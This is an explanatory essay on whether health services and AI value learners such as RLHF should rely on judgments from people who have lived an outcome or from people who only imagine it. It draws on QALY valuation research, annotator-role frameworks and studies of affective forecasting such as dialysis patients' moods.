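# Should AI systems that learn human values trust people who have lived an outcome over people who imagine it?

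## What is the dispute between patients and the public, and how does it resemble a problem in AI?

To decide how to spend limited money, health services compare treatments that do different things, such as a hip replacement and a cancer drug. To compare them, they use numbers for how good or bad it is to live in a given condition. These numbers come from people's judgments, and people who live with a condition usually rate it as less bad than people who have only read a description of it. Health economists have long disputed whose ratings should guide spending.

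Designers of AI systems face a similar choice. Many systems learn how to behave from the judgments of people who have often never lived through the outcome they are judging. A *value learner* is an AI system, or its training process, that infers what people value from their judgments, choices or reports. It can learn from an *experienced report*, a judgment by someone who is living through an outcome or has done so, or from a *hypothetical judgment* by someone who has only a description of it. An *insider* has lived through the outcome and an *outsider* has not.

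### Putting a number on a state of health

A *health state* is a description of a person's health, such as being unable to walk and having moderate pain. Researchers often describe states with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity for each of these areas, which makes 3,125 possible states. A patient's answers identify one state, and an economist converts it to a number using a *value set*, a table that scores every state.

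On the usual scale, 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. States that people judge worse than being dead get negative numbers. A common way to get these numbers is the *time trade-off*, which measures how many years of life a person would give up to avoid a state. An interviewer offers a choice between ten years in the state and a shorter time in full health, then varies the shorter time until the person finds the two equally good. Someone who settles on seven healthy years has valued the state at 7/10, or 0.70. There are too many states, 3,125, for one person to value them all, so researchers have people value a selection and fit a statistical model to estimate the rest.

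*Quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, are the years lived in a health state multiplied by the value of that state. Four years at 0.50 make 2 QALYs, as do two years in full health. A health service can then calculate each treatment's cost per QALY gained.

### What happens when patients supply the number

Patients tend to rate their own health state higher than members of the public rate a description of it. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, compared ratings from 2,099 injured New Zealanders and 396 members of the public on a scale from 0 to 100. For a state with moderate problems on all five EQ-5D questions, the injured people averaged 54.9 and the public 41.9, and the gap tended to be larger for worse states. But the injured people rated having no problems lower than the public did (85.4 against 96.6), and one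 earlier meta-analysis that Wilson and colleagues cite found no significant difference overall. Mental illness may also be an exception. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, point to evidence that people who have had mental health problems value such states lower than the public does, though those people were judging descriptions and not their own health. Part of the gap comes from *adaptation*, the changes in skill, activity, goals, feeling or expectation by which people come to live with a lasting condition. Another part comes from *misforecasting*, error in predicting how an outcome will feel or how one will judge it later.

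Patients' higher values can help or hurt patients, depending on the treatment. They raise the measured benefit of extending life in a health state and lower the measured benefit of curing it. Suppose the public values a state at 0.50 and patients value it at 0.70. A cure raises the value of each year to 1, so ten years of cure are worth 10 × (1 − 0.50) = 5 QALYs using the public's value and 10 × (1 − 0.70) = 3 using the patients'. Ten more years of life in the same state, without a cure, are worth 10 × 0.50 = 5 QALYs using the public's value and 10 × 0.70 = 7 using the patients'.

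| Treatment | QALYs if the state is worth 0.50 (public) | QALYs if it is worth 0.70 (patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Cure for 10 years | 5 | 3 |
| 10 more years of life in the state | 5 | 7 |
| Cure for 6 years, then 4 more years of life in the state | 5 | 4.6 |
| Cure for 4 years, then 6 more years of life in the state | 5 | 5.4 |

Trusting patients therefore favours prolonging life over cure, because the better life in the state is, the more people gain from extra years in it and the less they gain from escaping it. If each treatment costs £100,000, both the ten-year cure and the ten extra years cost £20,000 per QALY under public values. Under patient values, the cure costs about £33,000 per QALY and the extra years about £14,000. A treatment that provides *a* years of cure and *b* added years in a state of value *v* produces a gain of *a*(1 − *v*) + *bv*, which rises with *v* only when *b*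 is larger than *a*.

Gidwani, Saylor and Russell (2025), in *Health State Utility Values*, reach the same result in a tutorial that combines a review of published comparisons with equations and a numerical example. Patient values make a treatment look more cost-effective when it reduces deaths and less so when it reduces illness. For a treatment that does both, the result depends on how much of the gain comes from each. The tutorial challenges the common presumption that public values disadvantage disabled and chronically ill people. By this reasoning, a disability group that campaigned for patient values would strengthen the case for drugs that save its members' lives but weaken the case for treatments that relieve their symptoms.

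The effect can be large enough to matter in a real decision. Wilson and colleagues revisited an analysis of keyhole surgery for colon cancer, in which the advantage over open surgery was a faster recovery. They changed only the value assigned to the recovery period, raising it from 0.464 to 0.594, in line with what injured people had reported. In one of the two trials behind the analysis, the gain per patient fell from 0.049 QALYs to 0.037, and the cost per QALY rose by about a third, from $25,857 to $34,422.

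### Who judges, and what is judged

"Patients or the public" combines two separate questions: who judges a health state, and whether they judge their own present state or one described to them. Brazier and colleagues combine the possible answers to distinguish four kinds of study.

| | Judges a described state | Judges his or her own state |
|---|---|---|
| **Member of the public** | The usual national valuation survey | Large population surveys in Sweden and China |
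| **Patient** | Patients valuing states from a description | Patients valuing the condition they have |

Most research on the gap compares members of the public judging descriptions of health states with patients judging their own. Because both the judge and the state being judged differ, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from being a patient and how much from judging one's own life. Brazier and colleagues report that the gap tends to be much larger when people value their own state, which suggests that much of it comes from whose state is being judged. This makes sense, because a woman with arthritis who reads a description of blindness has no more experience of blindness than her healthy neighbour. Every patient is also a member of the public, so the two groups are not sharply separate, and the distinction that matters is whether a person has experienced the state.

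People who value their own health also have to use their imagination. In a time trade-off, a man with chronic lung disease has to weigh his present life against a shorter one in full health, which he may not have known for many years. Brazier and colleagues think imagining full health may be as hard for him as imagining his disease is for a healthy person. He also has to suppose that his condition will stay the same for, say, ten years and that he will then die. His answer measures *decision utility*, which is how strongly a person prefers to have or avoid a condition, as shown by their choices. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted this with *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad a condition feels while a person is living with it. Researchers try to measure experienced utility in other ways, such as contacting people at random moments of the day and asking how they feel. Brazier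 and colleagues therefore object to calling time trade-off values "experience-based", even when people are valuing their own health.

### Whose values count in the United Kingdom and Sweden

The United Kingdom uses the public's valuations of health states. In *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and six co-authors (2026) built the newest British scoring table from interviews with 1,200 adults who matched the population on age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Each person valued ten states by time trade-off, nearly always over video. Together they valued 102 states, and a model estimated the rest. The worst state scored −0.567, well below the score of 0 for being dead.

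The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments are good enough value for the National Health Service. In 2026 it proposed requiring this table in the standard analyses that companies submit, and it confirmed the requirement on 27 August that year, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a notice from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association. Patients' answers to the questionnaire establish which state they are in, and the public decides how bad that state is.

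Many other countries do much the same. In 2017, Brazier and colleagues listed Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands and Spain among the countries whose guidelines preferred the values that members of the public gave to health states described to them. Australia, Canada and Scotland would also accept the values that people gave to their own health. Defenders of using public values mostly argue that the public pays for the care, while critics mostly argue that patients know more about the conditions.

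Sweden was the well-known exception, but its rule has recently changed. TLV, the agency that decides which medicines the state subsidises, had advice dating from 2003 that preferred values from people in the health state over the average of a population to whom someone had described it. In December 2025, TLV's consultation *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025) proposed repealing that advice and moving its substance into new guidelines. Those guidelines, TLV's *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), have applied since 1 October 2026 and omit the old preference. They require QALY weights to start from asking patients in the health state how they experience their health-related quality of life. A company may ask those patients directly, by time trade-off for example, or have them fill in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D.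 If it uses a questionnaire, it must name the value set, but the guidelines do not specify whose judgments the set should contain. TLV's application template of June 2026, *Mall för hälsoekonomisk analys*, likewise calls for companies to describe and justify the value set and recommends none.

Read literally, the Swedish rule now specifies who describes the health state but not who values it. A company could give Swedish patients the questionnaire, score their answers with a table built from the public's judgments, and comply with the wording. It is less clear how the agency would receive such an application. In its consultation paper, the agency promised no substantive change in how it assesses medicines and said the rewording was meant to make its preferences clearer, so the old preference may well survive in practice.

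### How an AI system learns what people value

In *value learning*, an AI system infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of using a list of values written by programmers. The evidence can be choices, survey answers or ratings. For example, a program that observes commuters choosing a longer, quiet route over a short, noisy one can estimate how many extra minutes they will travel for quiet. The system always needs an assumption about how the evidence relates to people's values. A common assumption is that people usually choose the better option and occasionally make random mistakes.

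The best-known method of this kind is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate or rank highly. It begins with a language model that has already learned to write from a huge stock of text. Developers give the model a request and have it produce two answers. An *annotator*, a person whose ratings or labels help to train or test an AI system, reads both and marks the better one. After many thousands of such comparisons, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits the annotators' choices. A standard formula links the scores to the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

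P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the last step, the developers adjust the language model to write higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some variants skip the separate reward model, and some use another AI system for much of the rating. Software can also check a mathematical proof or a computer program automatically, but there is no such check for advice about how to live, so training on it still depends on a person's judgment or a model's imitation of that judgment.

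A man in the health state from the example above asks a chatbot whether he should have an operation. It would cure him, but he would live only six more years instead of ten in his current state. If that state is worth 0.50, the ten years are worth 5 QALYs, less than the 6 he would get with the operation, so he should have it. If the state is worth 0.70, the ten years are worth 7 QALYs, and he should decline. During training, annotators compare an answer that leans towards the operation with one that leans against it. Few of them have lived in his state. If they value it as the public does in health surveys, they will prefer the answer that leans towards surgery, and the reward model will learn to score that answer higher. The chatbot will then steer people towards an operation that leaves them worse off, at least by the value that patients themselves give the state.

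The formula has no term for what an annotator has been through. Hiring more annotators who haven't lived the outcome doesn't help, because averaging over many comparisons removes random errors but not errors that most of them share. The reward model will learn those shared errors as things people value.

The difficulty extends well beyond medicine. An annotator may have to score an answer about whether to emigrate at sixty, a proposal to pay parents who stay at home with small children, or a description of life in a religious community, typically without having experienced any of these. In one respect the annotator's task is harder than that of a person in a health survey, who at least receives a description of the health state. The annotator sees a piece of advice and has to guess what would result from following it, then what living with that result would be like.

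The QALY arithmetic does not transfer to reward scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so no score stands for full health or for being dead, and a reward model can rank two answers without putting any value on a year of life. The distinction between who judges and what is judged transfers much better. A developer who recruits wheelchair users to compare answers about deafness has changed who judges, but is still collecting hypothetical judgments. A developer who asks the man a year later how things turned out gets an experienced report. *Foresight feedback* consists of ratings people give before they know what came of an answer, and *hindsight feedback* consists of ratings they give once they know. Ordinary RLHF relies on foresight feedback, because annotators rate an answer within minutes of reading it.

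Finding insiders is hard in practice in both fields. From three online surveys of the general population, Brazier and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of the EQ-5D-5L states each affect at most 0.02% of people. To find 200 people in a state that rare, a researcher would have to screen a million. They describe the calculation as rough and say they would not want to defend its assumptions, but a developer looking for annotators who had lived through an uncommon outcome would have to screen people on a similar scale.

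## Are people asked for evidence or for a decision?

Suppose a town is considering a ban on lorries at night. The council asks people on the main road, as witnesses, how often the traffic wakes them, because only they know. Then the whole town votes, and every vote counts equally, including those of people who have never heard a lorry, because everyone pays for the roads and lives under the rules.

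Much of the dispute over whether to ask patients or the public comes from treating these two roles as one. Supporters of patients mostly argue that patients are better witnesses, while many supporters of the public argue that the public should be the voters. Both could be correct. The roles also call for different people. A developer who needs witnesses to an uncommon outcome has to search for people who have lived it, whereas a developer who needs voters can draw a random sample of the population.

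### Witnesses and voters in the health debate

Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed the arguments about who gives the most accurate information on the value of a health state. They screened 3,651 articles and found 82 that argued for asking either patients or the public. They sorted the arguments into 16 themes favouring patients and 19 favouring the public. Those totals are weak evidence of which side is stronger, because many themes mirror each other. For example, each side accuses the other of misjudging distant states of health, and each claims its own approach is better for patients.

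Five of the themes show how the debate divides between the two roles. The counts come from the articles the review lists under each theme.

| Argument | Side it supports | Articles | Role it gives people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients know what the state is like | Patients | 50 | Witness |
| Patients are the people most affected | Patients | 5 | Voter |
| The public pays, through tax or insurance | Public | 30 | Voter |
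| Patients have an interest in the result | Public | 24 | Witness, but a biased one |
| People who do not know their future health are impartial | Public | 17 | Voter |

Helgesson and colleagues think it is beyond question in many cases that patients know their health state, and they regard this knowledge as the most important difference between patients and people who only imagine the state. A woman who has used a wheelchair for ten years knows how long it takes her to get to work and how often she thinks about her legs. Because this is an argument about knowledge, someone could disprove it by showing that people in a health state know no more about it than people who have read a description. But the woman's knowledge gives her no special right to decide how much a health service spends on wheelchairs.

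Some people argue that the public should judge how bad an illness is because taxpayers fund health care. Helgesson and colleagues reject this argument, roughly because people who pay for health care may have a claim to decide how the money is spent, but they don't learn what an illness is like by paying.

The value of a health state is partly a measurement and partly a decision about how much length of life a health service will trade for quality of life. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about that trade-off. The public has a fair claim to settle it, but the usual survey doesn't ask it to. Respondents report only what they would personally give up to avoid the state. Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues (2005), in *Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?*, therefore object to calling the results "social values", since they are only averages of individual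 answers. The British survey of 1,200 adults matched its sample to the population, as a public decision would require, but it asked respondents for evidence about health states that most of them had not lived in.

**Patients have an interest in the result**, so their answers deserve some suspicion. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which weakens the case for treating them. This reply works for cures but not for treatments that prolong life, because higher ratings strengthen the case for those. A patient who wanted a life-extending drug and understood how QALYs are calculated would have a reason to exaggerate how good life is. Probably few patients answer so strategically, but their higher ratings don't rule it out. Taxpayers also have an interest, because they gain from lower spending.

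**Members of the public are impartial because they don't know their own future.** This argument uses the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi made famous, which asks what rules people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. A related argument treats public health care as insurance and concludes that the preferences that matter are those people have before they fall ill.

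But impartial people can still be badly informed, and someone who overestimates how bad deafness is will want too much insurance against it. Healthy respondents also know that they are healthy, so they are not really behind a veil of ignorance. One of the 82 articles, by Gandjour, even used Harsanyi's version of the argument to defend patients' preferences.

Helgesson and colleagues tentatively conclude that experience is the more accurate source. One of them had earlier published a set of values based on experience, and they disclose this as a possible influence on their interpretation. Their conclusion concerns only accuracy, and they stress that the question of who should decide policy needs a separate argument. Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues also consider the choice of whose values to use ultimately normative, but think evidence about the causes of the gap should inform it.

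### Three roles for an annotator

RLHF has the same ambiguity. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons an AI developer might act on an annotator's judgment.

Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. If an annotator disagrees with them, the designers can overrule her. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft threshold for hiring annotators.

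When annotators provide *evidence*, they tell the designers something they did not know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or what a community believes or prefers. Designers who ignored good evidence would be making a factual mistake.

Under *authority*, a judgment counts because of who made it, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature. A single annotator has no such authority, but a random or representative group might acquire it if the developer agreed to be bound by the group's judgments.

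Each role has consequences for how a developer should run the work.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' answers, or with other annotators' | Take the majority answer and treat disagreement as noise |
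| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare annotators with one another | A majority answer is often enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not expect agreement | Keep the proportions on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to produce this? | Do not expect agreement | Use a fair rule, such as majority voting |

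Lived experience qualifies people only to give evidence about an outcome. A representative sample will usually miss people who have lived a rare one. If a health state affects 0.02% of people, a random sample of 1,000 will include 0.2 of them on average, and about four samples in five will include none. A developer could therefore recruit a fair panel to vote on a decision without including anyone who can give evidence from experience.

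The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that this leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own view or their community's standards. Different annotators will choose differently, and the reward model will learn from the mixture. The equivalent in a health survey is the difference between asking "How many years would you give up to avoid this?" and asking "How should the health service weigh this condition against others?" Only the second question asks for a decision about public spending.

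Coyne considers agreement among annotators a reasonable check when they are reporting facts, but it is risky when most of them have not lived the outcome. If they share a mistaken picture of life with a disability, they will agree with one another, and the one annotator who has the disability will look unreliable. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing too often may remove the one with the best evidence.

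The case for taking a majority answer about facts rests on Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem. If people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. With 101 annotators who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, because outsiders tend to misjudge the outcome, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

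Health valuation has no obvious counterpart to extension, which would be like an agency dropping survey respondents who disagreed with its own economists. It does have counterparts to evidence and authority, and the British system uses both by having patients describe their state and the public value it. This division can make sense. Coyne thinks evidence and authority are the easiest roles to combine, and cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts bind people partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because their members are randomly selected. Authority and extension conflict. A developer that claims annotators represent the public but dismisses those who disagree with its staff appears to share responsibility for the system's behaviour with the public while keeping control for itself.

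Even a developer who wants only extension may need insiders. If its designers want the model to be right about how surgery turns out for people, annotators who know this will serve them better than annotators who imitate the designers' guesses. Coyne accepts that in such a case the developer should choose people for their ability to track the facts.

Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate questions and give each one the role that suits it. In the earlier example, a man asks a chatbot whether to have an operation that would cure him but shorten his life. What daily life is like with his condition and after the operation is a question of fact, and the natural people to ask are those who have lived each outcome. A representative public has some standing on whether chatbots should recommend operations at all or only set out the options. How much the man should care about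 four extra years is up to him.

The taxpayer argument is therefore much weaker in personal advice. The public has a claim on a health budget because the money is public, but it does not live with the result of this man's choice. An annotator who prefers the operation but has never been in his condition has neither firsthand knowledge of it nor a right to a say in his decision. The argument is strong again when an AI system helps to allocate public money, or when its advice to one person affects others.

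### What is the evidence about?

Two people can be equally reliable and still be reporting on different things. In *QALYs versus Experience*, a lecture to health economists, Kahneman (2008) traces experienced utility to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists usually use the word to mean decision utility, and the values behind QALYs are decision utilities whether patients or the public supply them.

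Kahneman suspects that when a sighted person values blindness in a time trade-off, her answer mainly measures how afraid she is of going blind. That fear may be a poor guide to how she would feel if it happened. In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, Dolan and Kahneman (2008) argue that decision utility is unlikely to provide meaningful information about experiences, and that economists should develop measures of experienced utility instead. In *Developing methods that really do value the 'Q' in the QALY*, Dolan (2008) proposes asking people in different states of health how they think and feel about their lives, so that nobody has to imagine an unfamiliar condition or trade away years of life.

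People can feel fine in a condition and still badly want to be rid of it. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study of people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Their moods were similar to those of healthy people. Yet when researchers asked them to imagine having 120 months to live, the median patient would have given up 18 of them to have normal bowel function for the rest. That values life with a colostomy at 102/120, or 0.85, of life with normal bowel function, while a measure based on mood would put it close to full health.

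Outsiders' ignorance cannot explain this gap, because both measures came from people living with the condition. Loewenstein and Ubel argue that a government guided by mood alone might see no loss in a rise in the number of people with paralysed legs, since many of them regain fairly normal moods. They think measures of mood leave out meaning, as well as capabilities, which are the things a person can do, even if they never do them.

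How far an outsider can correct an insider depends on whether the value of a health state includes lost opportunities or only how life feels from within. If it includes only how life feels, Helgesson and colleagues observe, no outside standard could show a patient's valuation to be wrong. If it also includes lost opportunities, an outsider may notice a loss that the insider no longer does. For example, a man who has gone deaf and stopped missing music still cannot hear it. Philosophers make the same point with the example of a contented slave, whose contentment does not show that slavery is harmless.

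Kahneman once believed that experience, added up over time, was the right measure of wellbeing, but in the lecture he abandons that view as untenable. He reports a correlation of about 0.4 between people's experienced happiness and their satisfaction with life, which might rise to 0.6 after correction for measurement error. Even then, one measure would account for only 36% of the variation in the other. He concludes that no single number is the utility of a health state. He would collect several measures from patients and the public, and leave policy-makers to make the hard choices between them. Loewenstein and Ubel also want to combine experienced and decision utility in ways that depend on the context.

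Using both measures is sensible, but it doesn't tell a developer how to combine them. A reward model gives each answer one score, so someone has to decide how much a good mood counts against an unfulfilled wish. Otherwise, the weighting will depend on accidents of the training data. More testimony will not settle the weighting, because a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, can agree with a critic about every colostomy patient's mood and still disagree about how well the patient's life is going. *Calculating QALYs*, a philosophical article on how a state may justify its valuations, objects to both kinds of measure because each relies on a controversial idea of wellbeing. For publicly funded care, then, what to measure is partly for voters to decide.

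*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar caution to everything that AI developers collect from annotators. It treats stated preferences as information about what matters, not as the thing that matters. In one of its examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. This is evidence about what would please those users, but it doesn't show that building the model would be good, given the law and the interests of writers. Annotators' comparisons are even narrower. They usually concern a particular quality, such as how helpful or harmless an answer is, so adding up many of them does not measure how well people's lives go.

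Tan and colleagues also mention two reasons for choosing annotators from the people a harm would affect most. Those people may deserve priority, or they may know more about the harm. A developer who relies on their knowledge can reasonably overrule them when better evidence turns up, but if the developer chose them because they deserve priority, better evidence alone does not end their claim to a say.

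### What members of the public think

If the public has authority over health spending, its opinion about whose answers to use should carry some weight. For *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2023) held six focus groups with 30 adults in Sheffield in 2018 and 2020. Participants imagined spending ten years in each of two health states, one mainly physical and the other including pain and anxiety or depression. They predicted how each would affect things such as their enjoyment, independence and relationships. The researchers then showed them how patients and other members of the public had answered. The public had expected physical problems to do more harm than patients reported, and mental health problems to do less.

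Participants were generally surprised that health services rely on imagined answers, and many were critical. They thought patients' answers were more accurate, although they noted that patients might exaggerate or understate their problems and had an interest in the outcome. One compared the practice to asking people what it is like to drive a Porsche instead of asking the man who owns one, and contrasted patients' "factual information" with the perceptions of "Mr taxpayer", who they said doesn't really know. Some still wanted the public to have a say, and participants discussed several ways to combine the groups' answers. They generally supported informing people before asking them, as long as the information did not play on their emotions.

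These participants seemed willing to rely on patients for much of the measuring, which a public with authority is entitled to do. But they were only 30 people in one city, and the presentation may have steered them by describing the public as overestimating and underestimating, which treats patients' answers as correct. The exercise also concerned the consequences of illness, a factual matter on which almost anyone would prefer to hear from people with experience. Participants did not have to decide how much length of life is worth giving up for quality.

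Powell and colleagues noticed that participants considered patients more accurate, yet some were unwilling to change their own answers after seeing what patients had said. If participants are being asked for evidence about what a condition is like, this would be stubborn, since someone who has only imagined the condition has good reason to defer to people who live with it. If they are being asked for a decision, it could be reasonable, because a person can believe everything patients report and still care more than patients do about being able to walk. The same ambiguity arises in RLHF when an annotator reads an insider's account and still prefers the answer that recommends surgery. Her choice between two answers doesn't show whether she is ignoring the evidence or values the extra years differently.

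## How do people who have not lived an outcome misjudge it?

Evidence from people who have lived an outcome is worth seeking only if people who haven't lived it get something wrong. Suppose an interviewer asks a healthy woman how she would feel if her kidneys failed and she needed haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. The interviewer explains that she would have treatment three times a week for about three hours, eat little salt or meat, and drink only small amounts. She will probably predict that she would feel bad more than good, but people who live this way report mostly pleasant moods. Her prediction can go wrong in several ways, few of which are specific to kidney failure.

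### From a description to a prediction

The woman starts with a description that covers what is peculiar to life on dialysis and omits nearly everything else, such as her job, her friends and what she watches in the evening. She has to imagine the rest, which a patient could remember, so the description can mislead her even if all of it is true. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave the same account of a patient's life to 49 people on dialysis and 49 healthy people. Participants estimated what their own moods would be in that life, on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients' estimates averaged 0.63, almost the same as their estimates for a typical week of their own (0.61), so the account seems to have been fair. The healthy people's estimates averaged −0.38.

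She then focuses on what she would lose. When people estimate how one change would affect their lives, they think mostly about what would change and too little about what would stay the same, which psychologists call the *focusing illusion*, or focalism. Nine hours a week on a machine is about 8% of a person's waking time. Tiredness and the diet would affect other hours too, but much of her week would go on as before. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. It is less clear whether focusing also explains the gap between patients and the public. Riis and colleagues mention two earlier studies whose results count against that explanation.

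She may also be judging the start of dialysis rather than life on it. The start is easier to picture because it is full of events, such as the diagnosis, the first needle and the cancelled holiday. The interviewer may then record her judgment of a few terrible weeks as a judgment of the next ten years.

Someone who does picture the third year can still assume that she would feel then as she felt in the first month, an error called *neglect of adaptation*. Riis and colleagues told 42 of their 49 healthy participants to imagine that they had already been on dialysis for at least a year, which should have moved their thoughts past the first weeks. Those 42 still predicted an average mood of −0.35. Imagining that a year has passed evidently doesn't help much if a person doesn't know how people adapt during that time.

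Such errors lead people to overestimate how strongly, or for how long, a future event will affect their feelings. Psychologists call this *impact bias*, and it applies to good events as well as bad ones.

### What dialysis patients felt during an ordinary week

Patients might exaggerate when they sum up their own lives, out of pride or because they don't want to seem like complainers. Riis and colleagues therefore matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education, and gave every participant a handheld computer for a week. For most participants, it beeped once at random in each 90-minute period of the day, and they recorded their mood just before the beep. Patients answered 39 prompts on average and healthy people 43. Before and after the week, participants also estimated what percentage of a week they would spend in each of five moods, which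 the researchers converted to an average.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Same week, from memory | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typical week, estimated at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without ever having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The recorded moods differed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, so dialysis may lower mood a little, but probably not by much. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their own mood from 0.67 to −0.38, a drop about eight times the recorded difference. They predicted a negative mood, while patients' recorded mood was positive. That kind of error is unusual, since people generally predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, according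 to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*.

The patients made a smaller mistake of the same kind. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy people averaged 0.83. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients may have imagined how good it would feel to recover and mistaken that for how healthy people ordinarily feel. So people can adapt to an illness without noticing how much they have adapted.

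A different error may explain some of the gap. Healthy people remembered their mood over the past week as 0.23 points worse than they had recorded it, while patients remembered theirs accurately. If healthy people also underestimate mood by that much when they imagine another life, this would explain roughly a fifth of the 1.08 points by which their predictions fell short of the patients' recorded mood.

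Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, which would matter if the miserable ones had refused. But the researchers also gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined, and their answers averaged 0.74. Nobody measured the patients before they fell ill, and this weakness is harder to fix. They had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, and the conclusion that they adapted comes from comparing them with other people. Patients may also use the scale differently, so that what they call "very pleasant" a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this, because in their earlier work the gap between patients and others grew when the points on the scale were more clearly defined.

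The study concerns only mood, and Riis and colleagues accept that healthy people may fear illness for other reasons too. A healthy person who would give up years of life to avoid dialysis is mistaken only if she would do so because she expects to be miserable.

### One stranger's report against a description

If imagination is this poor, a person might do better to ignore the description and ask someone who has lived the outcome. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (*Science*, 2009). National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes both experiments.

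In one study, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some women based their prediction on the man's photograph and a profile he had written. The others knew only how much another woman, a stranger, had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, each woman saw the information she had missed, so they all had the same information before the date. Predictions based on the stranger's report were off by half as much as those based on the profile and photograph. Yet 75% of the women believed that the profile and photograph would have led to the better prediction, and 84% believed they would for a future date.

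In the other experiment, 88 students wrote a story that they were told would be used to sort them into one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each label. The other half made their prediction knowing only how one student had felt on receiving the least flattering label. Everyone then received that label and was told, among other things, that their partners tend to leave them for someone more suitable. The predictions based on another student's reaction were off by 63% less than those based on the descriptions. A large majority of a separate group of 63 students, who only heard about the experiment, expected the descriptions to be more useful.

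These experiments are the most direct evidence for trusting reports from people who have lived an outcome, because they compare how well people predict their own later feelings from such a report and from a description of the outcome. They also avoid a weakness of the dialysis study, in which the people making predictions never went on dialysis.

Using another person's experience to predict one's own works when people differ from one another by less than they misjudge their own futures. Dialysis seems to meet that condition. If moods follow a bell curve, the spread in Riis and colleagues' data implies that two randomly chosen patients would differ in average mood by a little over half a point. Healthy people's predictions were off by more than a point. A healthy person who used a single patient's average mood instead of her own prediction would about halve her error, provided she would come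 to resemble the patients.

That proviso is demanding. Gilbert argues that people are more alike than they think, since nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies, and that neighbours are more alike still. But in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he also said that the method works poorly where reactions vary widely. He thought such cases were rare, but they may be more common among the decisions people bring to a chatbot, such as whether to have a child or join a religious community. A contented monk's experience, for example, is a poor guide to whether a man who has never wanted to pray would be happy in a monastery.

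The events were also brief and ordinary. A five-minute date is over before anyone can adapt to it, and the stranger and the predictor had nearly the same experience. But a person's report on dialysis could depend on whether she gives it in the second week or the third year, and the predictor needs to know which. Gilbert also requires the experience to be recent, because people are poor at remembering how happy they were. The dialysis data partly support him, since after only a week the healthy participants misremembered their mood by more than the difference in recorded mood between them and the patients.

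In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert says that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself. That claim is too broad to rest on two experiments, on dates and personality labels, with about 120 students. Walsh and Ayton (2009) also object in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* that Gilbert's team made people use the stranger's report by withholding all information about the event, which seldom happens in ordinary life. A person who has both the report and a description of the event must decide how much to rely on each, and most of Gilbert's participants would apparently have chosen the description.

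### How much of the error comes from the question?

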